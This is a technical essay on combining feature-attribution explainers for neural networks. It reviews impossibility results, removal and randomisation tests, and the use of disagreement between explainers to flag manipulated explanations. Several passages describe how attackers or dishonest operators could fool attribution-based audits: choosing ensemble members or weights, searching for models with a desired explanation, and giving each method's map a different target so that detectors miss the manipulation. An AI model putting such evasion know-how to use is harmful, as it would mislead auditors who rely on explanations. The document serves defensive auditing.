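The choice of input changes matters even for a linear model. Take f(x₁, x₂) = 3x₁ + x₂ at the input (1, 6), where the output is 9. The plain gradient is (3, 1), because raising x₁ by one unit adds 3 and raising x₂ by one unit adds 1. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives (3, 6), the amounts the two features contribute to the output.

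| Map, scaled to sum to one | x₁ | x₂ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain gradient | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Mean of the two | 0.54 | 0.46 |

Both attribution methods accurately measure different quantities, but their mean is accurate for neither and would lead a reader to conclude that the two features matter about equally. Averaging destroys information here because the methods disagree about what to measure, not because of noise.

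For more complicated models, Han and colleagues prove a "no free lunch" theorem. However well an explanation fits the network under one set of changes to the input, there is another set under which its worst error is at least d. Here d is the smallest worst-case error that any linear model could achieve over all inputs, and it is large for a strongly curved network. They conclude that nobody can pick a best explainer without first saying which changes matter.

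Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) raise a different objection in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. They study explainers that satisfy completeness and are linear. Linear here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated Gradients and SHAP satisfy both conditions.

Suppose two models each take a single feature. As the feature increases from its baseline to its input value, model A's output rises steadily from 0 to 1, while model B's rises from 0 to 2 halfway along and then falls back to 1. Completeness forces the feature's score to be 1 in both models, even though increasing the feature slightly more would raise A's output and lower B's. Averaging ten explainers that satisfy completeness would still give 1 for both models.

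Adding the plain gradient to the ensemble would distinguish A from B, since the gradient is negative for B. But if the defender keeps signs and scales each map by its absolute total, B's two maps become +1 and −1. Their mean is zero, which makes the feature look irrelevant.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove the general version for models as flexible as neural networks. For any behaviour near the input and any score for a feature, there is a model that behaves that way and gets that score from every complete and linear explainer with the same baseline. So a test that uses only these scores can't be guaranteed to beat guessing. For example, a test that is sure to catch at least 80% of the models that depend on a feature can also wrongly flag at least 80% of those that don't.

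This is a worst case over all possible models, and real training may produce better-behaved ones. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also ran experiments on eight datasets, with ten networks for each. They tested whether the scores revealed which direction to move a feature in, and whether the output was sensitive to that feature. On tabular data, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes beat SHAP and Integrated Gradients. On images, all five did about as well as guessing. But the image test changed one pixel at a time, while people read heat maps by region, so it is weaker evidence of whether a bright patch is in the right place.

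*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) concludes that users learn nothing new from common explanations unless they can assume that the model is simple or robust. Averaging several explanations doesn't justify that assumption.

### Judging a map by what it predicts

A defender can reply that an ensemble map only has to predict something useful about the model, such as how far the output will fall when someone removes part of the input, and doesn't have to estimate a true map. If the ensemble predicts this better than any of its members, it is a better map for that purpose, whatever the members were designed to measure. Decker and colleagues' version of the identity already works this way.

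This reply seems right to me in principle, but it makes the result depend on how the tester removes features.

 

Which attribution method scores best depends partly on how the tester disturbs the features. Han and colleagues showed this with a network that predicts life expectancy from 20 facts about a country. For 100 test cases, they disturbed the features that each method ranked lowest and checked how little the prediction changed. When they set those features to zero, LIME and Integrated Gradients were among the best methods. When they added Gaussian noise instead, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad did best.

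A map may be unnecessary for a narrow question. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task and then querying the model repeatedly. If a hospital wants to know whether a watermark affects a diagnosis, it can alter the watermark on many scans and rerun the model. This test doesn't use an explainer, so an attack tuned to one has nothing to manipulate.

### Removal tests disagree about plain averaging

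Rieger and Hansen's 2019 removal test favours the ensemble, which was the mean of maps from the plain gradient, Guided Backpropagation, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients. They divided each ImageNet photograph into about 300 segments and replaced the segments with an uninformative value, starting with those the map scored highest. A higher result means the network's output fell faster.

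| Network | Best single explainer | Mean of five |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inception | 78.7 (Grad-CAM) | 79.9 |
| ResNet101 | 77.8 (Grad-CAM) | 81.1 |
| ResNet50 | 80.9 (Guided Backpropagation) | 80.9 |
| VGG19 | 86.1 (Grad-CAM) | 86.6 |
| Xception | 75.0 (SmoothGrad) | 76.7 |

The mean did better than the best single explainer on four networks and tied with it on the fifth. The standard errors are below 0.05, so chance doesn't explain even the smallest of the four differences. The best single explainer varied between networks, so for a defender who had to choose one in advance, the mean's advantage would have been larger than the table shows.

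But a map can score respectably on this test without describing the model. Rieger and Hansen included a Sobel filter, which marks the edges in a picture and uses no information about the network, and LIME failed to beat it on at least some of the networks. The filter can do well because edges tend to lie on objects, and removing objects confuses classifiers.

The ensemble's advantage was less clear in the earlier comparison with regions that people had marked as important. The mean tied with SmoothGrad on ResNet101 and led the best single explainer by 0.66 to 0.65 on ResNet50 and by 0.64 to 0.60 on VGG19. The standard errors reached almost 0.05, and Rieger and Hansen conclude that the ensembles don't surpass the best single method.

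The plain mean did worse in other removal tests. Decker and colleagues removed the top 10% of pixels on a ResNet-18 and recorded the change in their confidence measure, where a more negative number is better. The change was −3.09 with Guided Backpropagation's map but only −2.21 with the plain mean of seven explainers. Weights tuned for both stability and faithfulness did better than either, at −3.30.

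Xu and colleagues combined ten explainers and masked the 20 highest-ranked patches of 14 × 14 pixels, about 8% of a 224 × 224 image. The table shows the network's accuracy after masking and a second score based on whether its predictions changed. Lower is better for both. The skin images come from the medical dataset DermaMNIST, and the network is a ResNet-18 in both cases.

| Map | ImageNet, accuracy | ImageNet, second score | Skin images, accuracy | Skin images, second score |
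| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best single explainer | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Plain average of ten | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Borda count, all ten | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Borda count, filtered set | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Reciprocal rank fusion, all ten | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| Reciprocal rank fusion, filtered set | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.54 |

The plain average scored worse than the best single explainer in every column. Voting over a filtered set scored best in three of the four columns, but it scored worse than the best single explainer on ImageNet's second score.

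Xu and colleagues' choice of explainers may account for much of the difference between their result and Rieger and Hansen's. Five of their ten explainers, including Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, compute something close to the gradient multiplied by the input, so up to half the votes go to that one quantity. Another two, Guided Backpropagation and the related Deconvolution, have a fault that randomisation checks expose. Xu and colleagues also did not include Grad-CAM, which was the best single explainer on three of Rieger and Hansen's networks.

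### What the filter assumes

The filter comes from the theory of voting, which treats each ranking as a noisy copy of one correct ranking. If π* is the correct ranking, the probability of observing the ranking π is proportional to

exp(−γ d(π, π*))

where d is the distance between the two rankings and γ sets how quickly errors become rare. With γ = 0.7, each extra unit of distance roughly halves a ranking's probability. The theory also assumes that the rankings are independent.

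Nobody knows π*, so Xu and colleagues use the combined ranking in its place:

1. Take the top n explainers and combine their rankings for each image.
2. Measure the distance from each explainer's ranking to the combined one.
3. Use a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which compares two distributions, to check whether these distances fit the assumed noise.
4. Use the smallest n that passes.

This is the "true map" premise applied to rankings, and passing the test doesn't prove it. Explainers that share an error will cluster around a wrong combined ranking as closely as accurate explainers cluster around a right one. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a ground-truth ranking may not exist.

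They also don't explain how they rank the explainers to choose the top n. If the ranking reflects quality, the improvement could come from dropping the worst explainers. Combining the best three or four without the noise test would have been a useful control, but the published results compare the filtered set only with all ten.

Independence seems to matter less. Xu and colleagues trained separate models on separate parts of the data to make the explanations closer to independent, and found no meaningful difference in the explanations' quality. Independence may still matter against an attacker, because the experiment didn't measure shared weaknesses.

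### Buying stability with a member that ignores the model

A defender can make any ensemble more stable by adding an edge map of the input. A change too small to see hardly moves the edges in a photograph, so the edge map barely responds to an attack. If the edge map has weight w in the average, the ensemble map moves about (1 − w) times as far as the average of the other members. At a weight of one half, the ensemble looks twice as stable, but half of its weight is on a map that doesn't depend on the model.

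Tuning the weights for stability makes this worse. Decker and colleagues' method minimises the average change in the combined map. An edge map adds almost no change, so the method would give nearly all the weight to any edge map among the members. Tuning for faithfulness as well should limit this, though the Sobel filter's performance suggests that a removal test may not penalise an edge map heavily.

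Some popular explainers behave rather like edge detectors, which don't belong in an ensemble meant to explain a model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests to find such explainers. The first replaces the network's trained weights with random ones, starting at the output and working back towards the pixels, and compares the maps before and after. The second trains a new network on the same images with shuffled labels, so that it can only memorise the labels. A map that describes what the network learned should change in both tests.

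Adebayo et al. (2018) ran the weight test on an Inception v3 network for ImageNet, randomising its weights in 17 stages, and on small networks for pictures of digits and clothing. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Guided Backpropagation by Grad-CAM, gave almost the same maps even when the whole network was random. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) later found a bug in the code that had exaggerated this similarity for the early layers, but they confirmed the main result, that randomising the last layer leaves the Guided Backpropagation map unchanged.

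Whether Grad-CAM passes also depends on the measure. By structural similarity on Inception, its maps stayed about as close to the originals as Guided Backpropagation's did. Coarse, smooth maps may score as similar on that measure even when they highlight somewhat different places.

The signed scores from Integrated Gradients lost their correlation with the originals almost as soon as the top layers became random, but their absolute values stayed correlated, and the outline of the bird in the test photograph was still visible. The method multiplies a gradient by the difference between the input and the baseline, so the picture shows through even if the gradient is random. A defender who takes absolute values to stop scores from cancelling therefore discards the signs, which responded most clearly to the model.

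### Why some LRP maps ignore the last layers

Sixt and colleagues found the same fault in several versions of LRP. One version, α1β0, passes back only positive contributions, so each layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries. A long product of such matrices tends to send every starting vector in the same direction.

A small example shows how quickly this happens. Suppose every layer has two neurons, and each neuron sends two thirds of its relevance to the neuron in the same position in the previous layer and one third to the other neuron in that layer. Let the relevance for "cat" start as (1, 0) and the relevance for "dog" as (0, 1).

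| Layers passed | Map for "cat" | Map for "dog" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.667, 0.333) | (0.333, 0.667) |
| 2 | (0.556, 0.444) | (0.444, 0.556) |
| 5 | (0.502, 0.498) | (0.498, 0.502) |

After five layers, the two classes have almost the same map. In a test on a real network, VGG-16, the α1β0 maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on one photograph were nearly identical. The last layers determine which class the network predicts, so a map that doesn't depend on them can't explain why the network predicted one class over the other.

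Sixt and colleagues tested 200 images on each of three networks. The common α2β1 version of LRP also converged, even though it passes back some negative relevance. DeepLIFT and the basic LRP rule, which in simple ReLU networks equals the gradient multiplied by the input, did not converge. An auditor who sees only "LRP" on a list of members therefore can't tell whether the map depends on the whole network.

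Removal tests can miss this fault. Guided Backpropagation tied with the plain mean on ResNet50 in Rieger and Hansen's test and beat it in Decker and colleagues' test. It was also the most stable single explainer under random noise on three of the five networks Decker and colleagues tested, so tuning for stability will tend to favour it. Sixt and colleagues note that a stricter removal test, which retrains the network after each removal, also fails to separate the two groups. Guided Backpropagation and Integrated Gradients scored equally badly on it, both worse than a random ranking.

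Rieger and Hansen's ensemble for the attack experiments gave Guided Backpropagation a third of the weight. Including it didn't clearly make the ensemble more stable, since direct attacks changed its map about as much as they changed the other methods' maps. Insensitivity to the model and resistance to an attacker are separate properties, so a tester has to measure both.

Some researchers dispute what the randomisation checks prove. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the choice of task can confound them, and describes tasks on which Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient do equally well. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) interprets maps from methods like Guided Backpropagation as showing the input information the network uses, rather than scoring the inputs. Sixt and colleagues concede that low-level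 features may be enough for some uses, such as finding signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. But an auditor who wants to know why a model preferred one class to another still needs a map that changes with the class.

### Choosing members to get a convenient map

The person who runs the ensemble can also manipulate the result without changing the input or the model. Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023) describe in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* how an explanation provider can exploit disagreement between methods by returning whichever explanation suits it.

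With an ensemble, the operator can still choose among many explanations. Ten explainers give 1,023 possible sets of members, and with three ways of scaling the maps and four ways of combining them, there are about 12,000 possible ensembles. If only 1% of these give gender a low score, the operator has about 120 to choose from and can present any of them as a reasonable combination of established methods.

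Weights give the operator even finer control over the combined score. *MESD*, for instance, allows weights that are "user-specified or optimized". Suppose three explainers give gender scores of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.05. Equal weights give 0.27, while weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 give 0.12. A weighted average can't go below the lowest individual score, so the operator could get a lower result by showing only the third explainer, but an average of three methods looks more impartial.

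An operator who trains the model can also choose one that gives the explanation they want. In *X-Hacking*, Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024) searched among models of similar accuracy for one with a desired explanation, much as a dishonest scientist might try many analyses until one gives a significant result. For susceptible features, a guided search was about three times as fast as random sampling. Datasets with redundant features were the most vulnerable, because a model can rely on one of these features instead of another with little loss of accuracy. The explanation may describe the chosen model correctly, in which case no faithfulness check will reveal the selection.

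The obvious remedy is to fix the recipe before anyone sees a map. Sarpong and Commey trace many failures of attribution to choices that a report leaves unstated, such as the baseline or the way an explainer alters the input. For an ensemble, the written recipe should include:

- every explainer, with its exact rule, baseline, noise level and number of samples
- the model output that the maps explain
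- the treatment of signs, resolution and scale
- the combination rule, and either the weights or the procedure and random seeds that produce them
- the tests that the ensemble must pass, with their thresholds

An auditor who is worried about the model's owner may not want to publish this list before receiving a fixed copy of the model. The auditor can instead publish a cryptographic hash of the list, which acts as a short fingerprint, and reveal the list after the audit. Anyone can then confirm that the recipe didn't change. This stops selection only if the person who writes the recipe hasn't already tried alternatives on the same model, so the owner shouldn't write it.

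### A procedure for checking an ensemble

The following checks need the model, about 100 ordinary images for the final results, and a separate set of images for choosing which attribution methods to combine. Each check uses an edge map as a control.

1. **Randomise the model.** Replace the weights layer by layer from the output, and compare the maps before and after for each member and for the ensemble. Use both signed and absolute scores. Testing only the ensemble isn't enough. If three members have unrelated maps with equal variance and one ignores the model completely, the ensemble's correlation with its original map falls to about 0.33, which could pass for a healthy change.
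2. **Ask for another class.** Compute the maps for the predicted class and for a random one. This takes only one extra map per explainer, and it catches the fault that Sixt and colleagues found. In their tests, the structural similarity between the two maps was very close to 1 for the faulty explainers and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others.
3. **Remove features in several ways.** Blur them, replace them with an average value and add noise, and try both small and large regions. Include a random order and the edge map as controls. If the ensemble wins only with one kind of removal, report the result for that kind alone.
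4. **Compare with the best member.** Choose the best member on the separate images, so that luck doesn't flatter it, and then compare it with the ensemble on the final ones. Also leave out each member in turn. A member whose absence improves the removal score should go, unless it adds measured resistance to attacks.
5. **Swap in the edge map.** Replace one member with the edge map and repeat the stability and removal tests. If the ensemble becomes more stable and its removal score hardly falls, those tests can't distinguish an informative member from an uninformative one.
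6. **Test a model whose relevant features are known.** Real models rarely come with correct attributions, which is why *XAI-Units* (2025) provides small test cases for explainers. For images, a tester can train a network with the same architecture on photographs whose labels depend only on the colour of a small square. Changing the square should change the prediction, and altering the rest of the picture should not. Once the tester has confirmed both, the ensemble map should put most of its score on the square.

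The randomisation step takes little compute for most explainers. With a network randomised in 17 stages, 100 images require 1,800 maps per member, including those from the network before randomisation. LIME, however, needs a thousand passes per map, or 1.8 million in total, so it makes sense to run it on fewer images or at only a few of the stages.

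## Using disagreement between explainers as a warning

When an attacker manipulates one attribution method in an ensemble, that method's map usually becomes less similar to the others, but averaging the maps hides this. AGG-Var uses the disagreement to lower the scores of some features, but it also returns a single map. A defender can instead keep the separate maps, measure how well each pair agrees, and flag any input on which the agreement is unusual for that model.

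Suppose an ensemble has three attribution methods, and the maps from any two of them normally share about 60% of their brightest pixels. On one image, the maps from methods 2 and 3 still share 60%, but the map from method 1 shares only 15% with each of them. Method 1 is probably the one that was manipulated. With only two methods, the defender would know that something had changed but not which map to distrust.

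### How much explainers disagree on ordinary inputs

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies. Of them, 22 almost always ran several explainers on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. Nearly all thought that raw scores from different explainers couldn't be compared, so they compared which features ranked highest, in what order and with which signs.

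Krishna and colleagues based six measures on these habits. Suppose explainer A ranks the features behind a loan decision as income (+), debt (−), age (+), and explainer B ranks them as income (+), age (−), debt (−).

| Measure | What it calculates | A and B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Feature agreement | Share of top features that appear in both lists | 1.00 |
| Rank agreement | Share that also have the same position | 0.33 |
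| Sign agreement | Share that appear in both lists with the same sign | 0.67 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same position and sign | 0.33 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman correlation of the two rankings, from −1 to 1 | 0.50 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of feature pairs in the same order | 0.67 |

The study compared the plain gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, LIME and KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that needs only the model's outputs. The four datasets covered criminal defendants, loan applicants, news articles and photographs. Nobody had manipulated the inputs.

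For a neural network that predicted defendants' risk scores from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of explainers had a negative rank correlation on several defendants. On news text, most pairs had a rank agreement below 0.1 among the top 11 words. On photographs, the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored whole segments, but 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels.

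Newer measurements also show a lot of disagreement. Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Genomic Model Research Must Move Beyond Anecdotal Evaluation of Interpretability Methods*, ran five explainers on three models that predict where proteins bind to DNA. The pair of explainers that agreed most had an average rank correlation of only 0.37, and the pair that agreed least had −0.02. DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients agreed most on the top 20 positions, sharing about 13 of them. Their Jaccard index (shared positions divided by all positions in either list) was 0.49.

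*A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (2026) found average Jaccard indices between 0.17 and 0.33 for five explainers of a language model. Agreement was lowest for a vague category that the model usually got wrong. Perhaps explainers disagree more when a model has no clear evidence, but the comparison used only one abstract per category. The type of task may matter too. *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning* (2026) reports high agreement between most explainers for models that predict numbers, and much less for classifiers.

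### Setting the threshold

Much of this disagreement arises because explainers compute different quantities, so a fixed rule such as "flag any correlation below 0.5" would flag almost every input for some models. The defender needs to measure how closely each pair of explainers usually agrees on trusted inputs and look for departures from that level.

Some pairs of explainers are useless as a warning. For example, the correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad on photographs is already almost zero, so an attack can hardly lower it. A pair that normally agrees closely gives a clearer signal, but if the two explainers agree because they do nearly the same thing, one attack may manipulate both. The most useful pairs agree closely on ordinary inputs but have different weaknesses.

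The threshold also has to fit the model. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, compared attribution maps from three chest X-ray networks before and after fine-tuning, using only images that all the networks classified correctly both times. LayerCAM changed least on InceptionV3, while Grad-CAM++ changed least on DenseNet201. Both methods are relatives of Grad-CAM. On the third network, the regions that Grad-CAM++ highlighted before and after fine-tuning had an average Jaccard index of only 0.38. A defender should therefore measure the usual agreement between explainers again after any retraining, even if accuracy hasn't fallen.

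The usual level of agreement can also vary between kinds of input. *GRANITE* (2026) looks for regions of the feature space where explanations agree. A defender could set a separate threshold for each region, but would need enough trusted inputs in every one.

Testing many pairs separately produces more false alarms. Five members form ten pairs, and if each pair independently flags its lowest 5% of ordinary inputs, 40% of ordinary inputs trigger at least one alarm. The pairs won't be independent, because all the explanations come from the same model, as Xu and colleagues point out. It is safer to combine the pairs into one score, such as the most unusual result among the ten, and set the threshold on that score.

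The defender should also flag unusually high agreement. Unmanipulated explainers often have correlations below 0.4, so if an attacker drives every explainer to the same false map, their agreement will be suspiciously high.

### Most alarms are false

Suppose that a hospital checks 10,000 scans, of which 10 have been manipulated. The detector catches 90% of manipulated scans and wrongly flags 5% of the others:

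| | Scans | Alarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Manipulated | 10 | 9 |
| Ordinary | 9,990 | about 500 |
| Total | 10,000 | about 509 |

Only 9 of the 509 alarms are real, or about one in 57. For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to 0.09%. Checking that rate takes a lot of data, because 10,000 trusted scans would produce only about nine false alarms.

A stricter threshold also misses more attacks. If a detector with the rates above has scores that follow two bell curves of equal width, one for ordinary scans and one for manipulated scans, it would catch only about four of the ten manipulated scans with the threshold set for a false alarm rate of 0.09%.

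A second check on the flagged scans is more practical than asking a doctor to review all 509. Running LIME on them takes about 509,000 passes through the model, compared with 10 million for all the scans. If the second check had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent, it would leave 8 real alarms and 25 false ones. But an odd scan that makes one pair of explainers disagree may well do the same to another pair, so the actual number of false alarms would probably be higher.

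Poor image quality could also cause false alarms. Kanamugire and Djoumessi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested malaria classifiers on blood-cell images with added noise and blur. Grad-CAM's maps kept a rank correlation above 0.9 with the original maps under mild corruption but changed substantially under severe noise. If different explainers react differently to noise, a dirty microscope could trigger repeated alarms without any attacker.

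### X-Ensemble detects a different attack

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretability is a Kind of Safety*, built X-Ensemble, a detector that uses several explainers' maps. It looks for altered images that make the classifier give a wrong answer, not for images whose explanations have been manipulated.

X-Ensemble makes attribution maps with the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation and LRP. For each map, a separate small neural network predicts whether the image is clean or altered, and a fifth network makes the same prediction from the image itself. A random forest combines the five predictions. If the combined prediction is that the image is altered, the system adds random noise to some of the pixels that an explainer scored highest and classifies the image again.

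Wang and colleagues tested the detector on pictures of clothing and on CIFAR-10, using eight versions of five attacks. They measured AUC, the chance that the detector gives a random altered image a more suspicious score than a random clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The table averages their CIFAR-10 results over the eight attack versions, which were also used to train the detectors.

| Detector | Attacker knows the classifier but not the detector | Attacker has only a substitute classifier |
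| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain gradient map | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| Integrated Gradients map | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| Guided Backpropagation map | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| LRP map | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| Image only, no explainer | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| X-Ensemble | 0.99 | 0.87 |

X-Ensemble did well when the attacker knew the classifier, but the network that saw only the image reached 0.94. The plain gradient and Integrated Gradients maps were less useful than the image. Guided Backpropagation did well even though it fails the randomisation checks, so a map can help detect an attack without explaining the model faithfully.

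Even a high AUC doesn't solve the false alarm problem. If the scores for attacked and normal cases follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.98 corresponds to catching 90% of attacks with false alarms on about 5% of normal cases, as in the hospital example.

Wang and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about the detector. In the first test, they altered images to fool one of the five small networks. Between 26% and 45% of these images escaped the complete detector, but only about a tenth of those also fooled the classifier. In the second test, the attacker tried to fool the classifier and the small networks together. The table compares the whole system's accuracy under this attack with its accuracy when the attacker used the same three algorithms without knowing about the detector.

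| Images | No attack | Attacker unaware of the detector | Attacker aware of it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clothing | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| ImageNet, 20 classes | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.78 |

Knowing about the detector gave the attacker no advantage, and Wang and colleagues conclude that it is very hard to fool every part of the detector at once. They may be right, but the results would be the same if the attacker's search was too weak to use the extra knowledge. The attack also left out the network that examines LRP maps, because Wang and colleagues considered LRP impossible to differentiate as the attack required. Dombrowski and colleagues had already solved that problem by smoothing the network being explained.

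X-Ensemble probably wouldn't work unchanged against manipulated explanations. Its training images came from attacks that changed the prediction without controlling the maps. It also never compares two maps directly, since each small network takes only one as input and outputs a verdict. No part of it is designed to detect when two maps each look natural but highlight different objects. A defender would need to train and test a detector on images whose predictions are unchanged but whose maps are false.

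### What the attacker now has to do

To avoid an alarm, the attacker has to shift the explainers' attributions together and keep their agreement within its usual range. This is at least as hard as attacking the mean attribution alone, because it adds a second condition.

How much harder it is depends on the members. In the earlier linear model, if the members are equally sensitive and have perpendicular directions, the smallest change that moves the mean already moves every member by the same amount. Checking their agreement then adds nothing. It helps most when one member is much more resistant than the rest. Take the earlier pair in which the second member moves only a tenth as far as the first for the same change:

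| Gap between the members' movements that the detector tolerates | Change needed to move the mean by one unit |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 10.05 |
| 0.5 | 7.60 |
| 1.0 | 5.22 |
| 1.5 | 3.05 |
| Any gap (no detector) | 1.99 |

A strict detector recovers the second member's resistance. But if the members often differ by 1.5 units on ordinary inputs, the defender has to tolerate that gap and loses most of the benefit.

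Even a strict detector gives no guarantee, because there may be a small change that alters every method's map. Using the same target map for every method would produce suspiciously high agreement. An attacker can avoid this by setting each method's target to the map that method genuinely produces for another photograph. The false maps then disagree about as much as genuine ones do.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes letting developers control how much explainers disagree when they train a model. This could reduce false alarms, but a dishonest developer could also use it to make the explainers agree on a misleading attribution map. An auditor therefore shouldn't treat close agreement as proof that a map is right.

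### What to show a user

Users who see several maps without guidance have to choose between them themselves. In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and engineers pairs of explanations for the same prediction. Participants chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it, compared with 7% for the gradient multiplied by the input. They often based their choices on a method's theory or publication date, their own intuition, or the habit of using LIME and SHAP for tabular data. Of the 14 who had met such conflicts at work, seven relied on personal rules, five had no way to resolve them and two suggested using measures such as faithfulness. An attacker who fools the most popular explainer could therefore mislead users even when the other maps are correct.

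A better display shows the ensemble map first, then the members' maps at the same size and colour scale, and finally a map of where they differ. To make the difference map, Kanamugire and Djoumessi rescale two maps to run from 0 to 1 and take the absolute difference at each pixel. They mark a pixel as disputed if its difference is more than one standard deviation above the average difference in that image. A separate agreement map marks pixels that score well above average in both maps. The agreement map is more informative than the mean, which can be high when only one explainer highlights a pixel.

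On one malaria network, Grad-CAM and a similar method agreed on the centre of the parasite but differed near its outer boundary, a pattern a doctor could interpret. The differences between Integrated Gradients and SHAP looked like salt-and-pepper noise, so it makes sense to pool such maps into patches before comparing them.

A threshold based on the average and standard deviation of the differences between explainers within a single image can't show how serious a disagreement is. If every difference became a hundred times smaller, the average and standard deviation would shrink by the same factor, and the same pixels would stay marked. For a warning, the defender should instead use a fixed threshold computed from trusted inputs, such as the difference that only 5% of patches in those inputs exceed.

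With more than two attribution methods, the display can show the range of scores in each patch (the highest minus the lowest). The standard deviation makes a single outlier harder to see as the ensemble grows. If one method's score differs by 1 from a score shared by all the others, the standard deviation is 0.47 with three methods but only 0.30 with ten, while the range is 1 in both cases.

The display should also show how often ordinary inputs produce this much disagreement, and state that most alarms are false. It shouldn't imply that the prediction is wrong, because Kanamugire and Djoumessi found similar patterns of disagreement whether or not the classifier was right.
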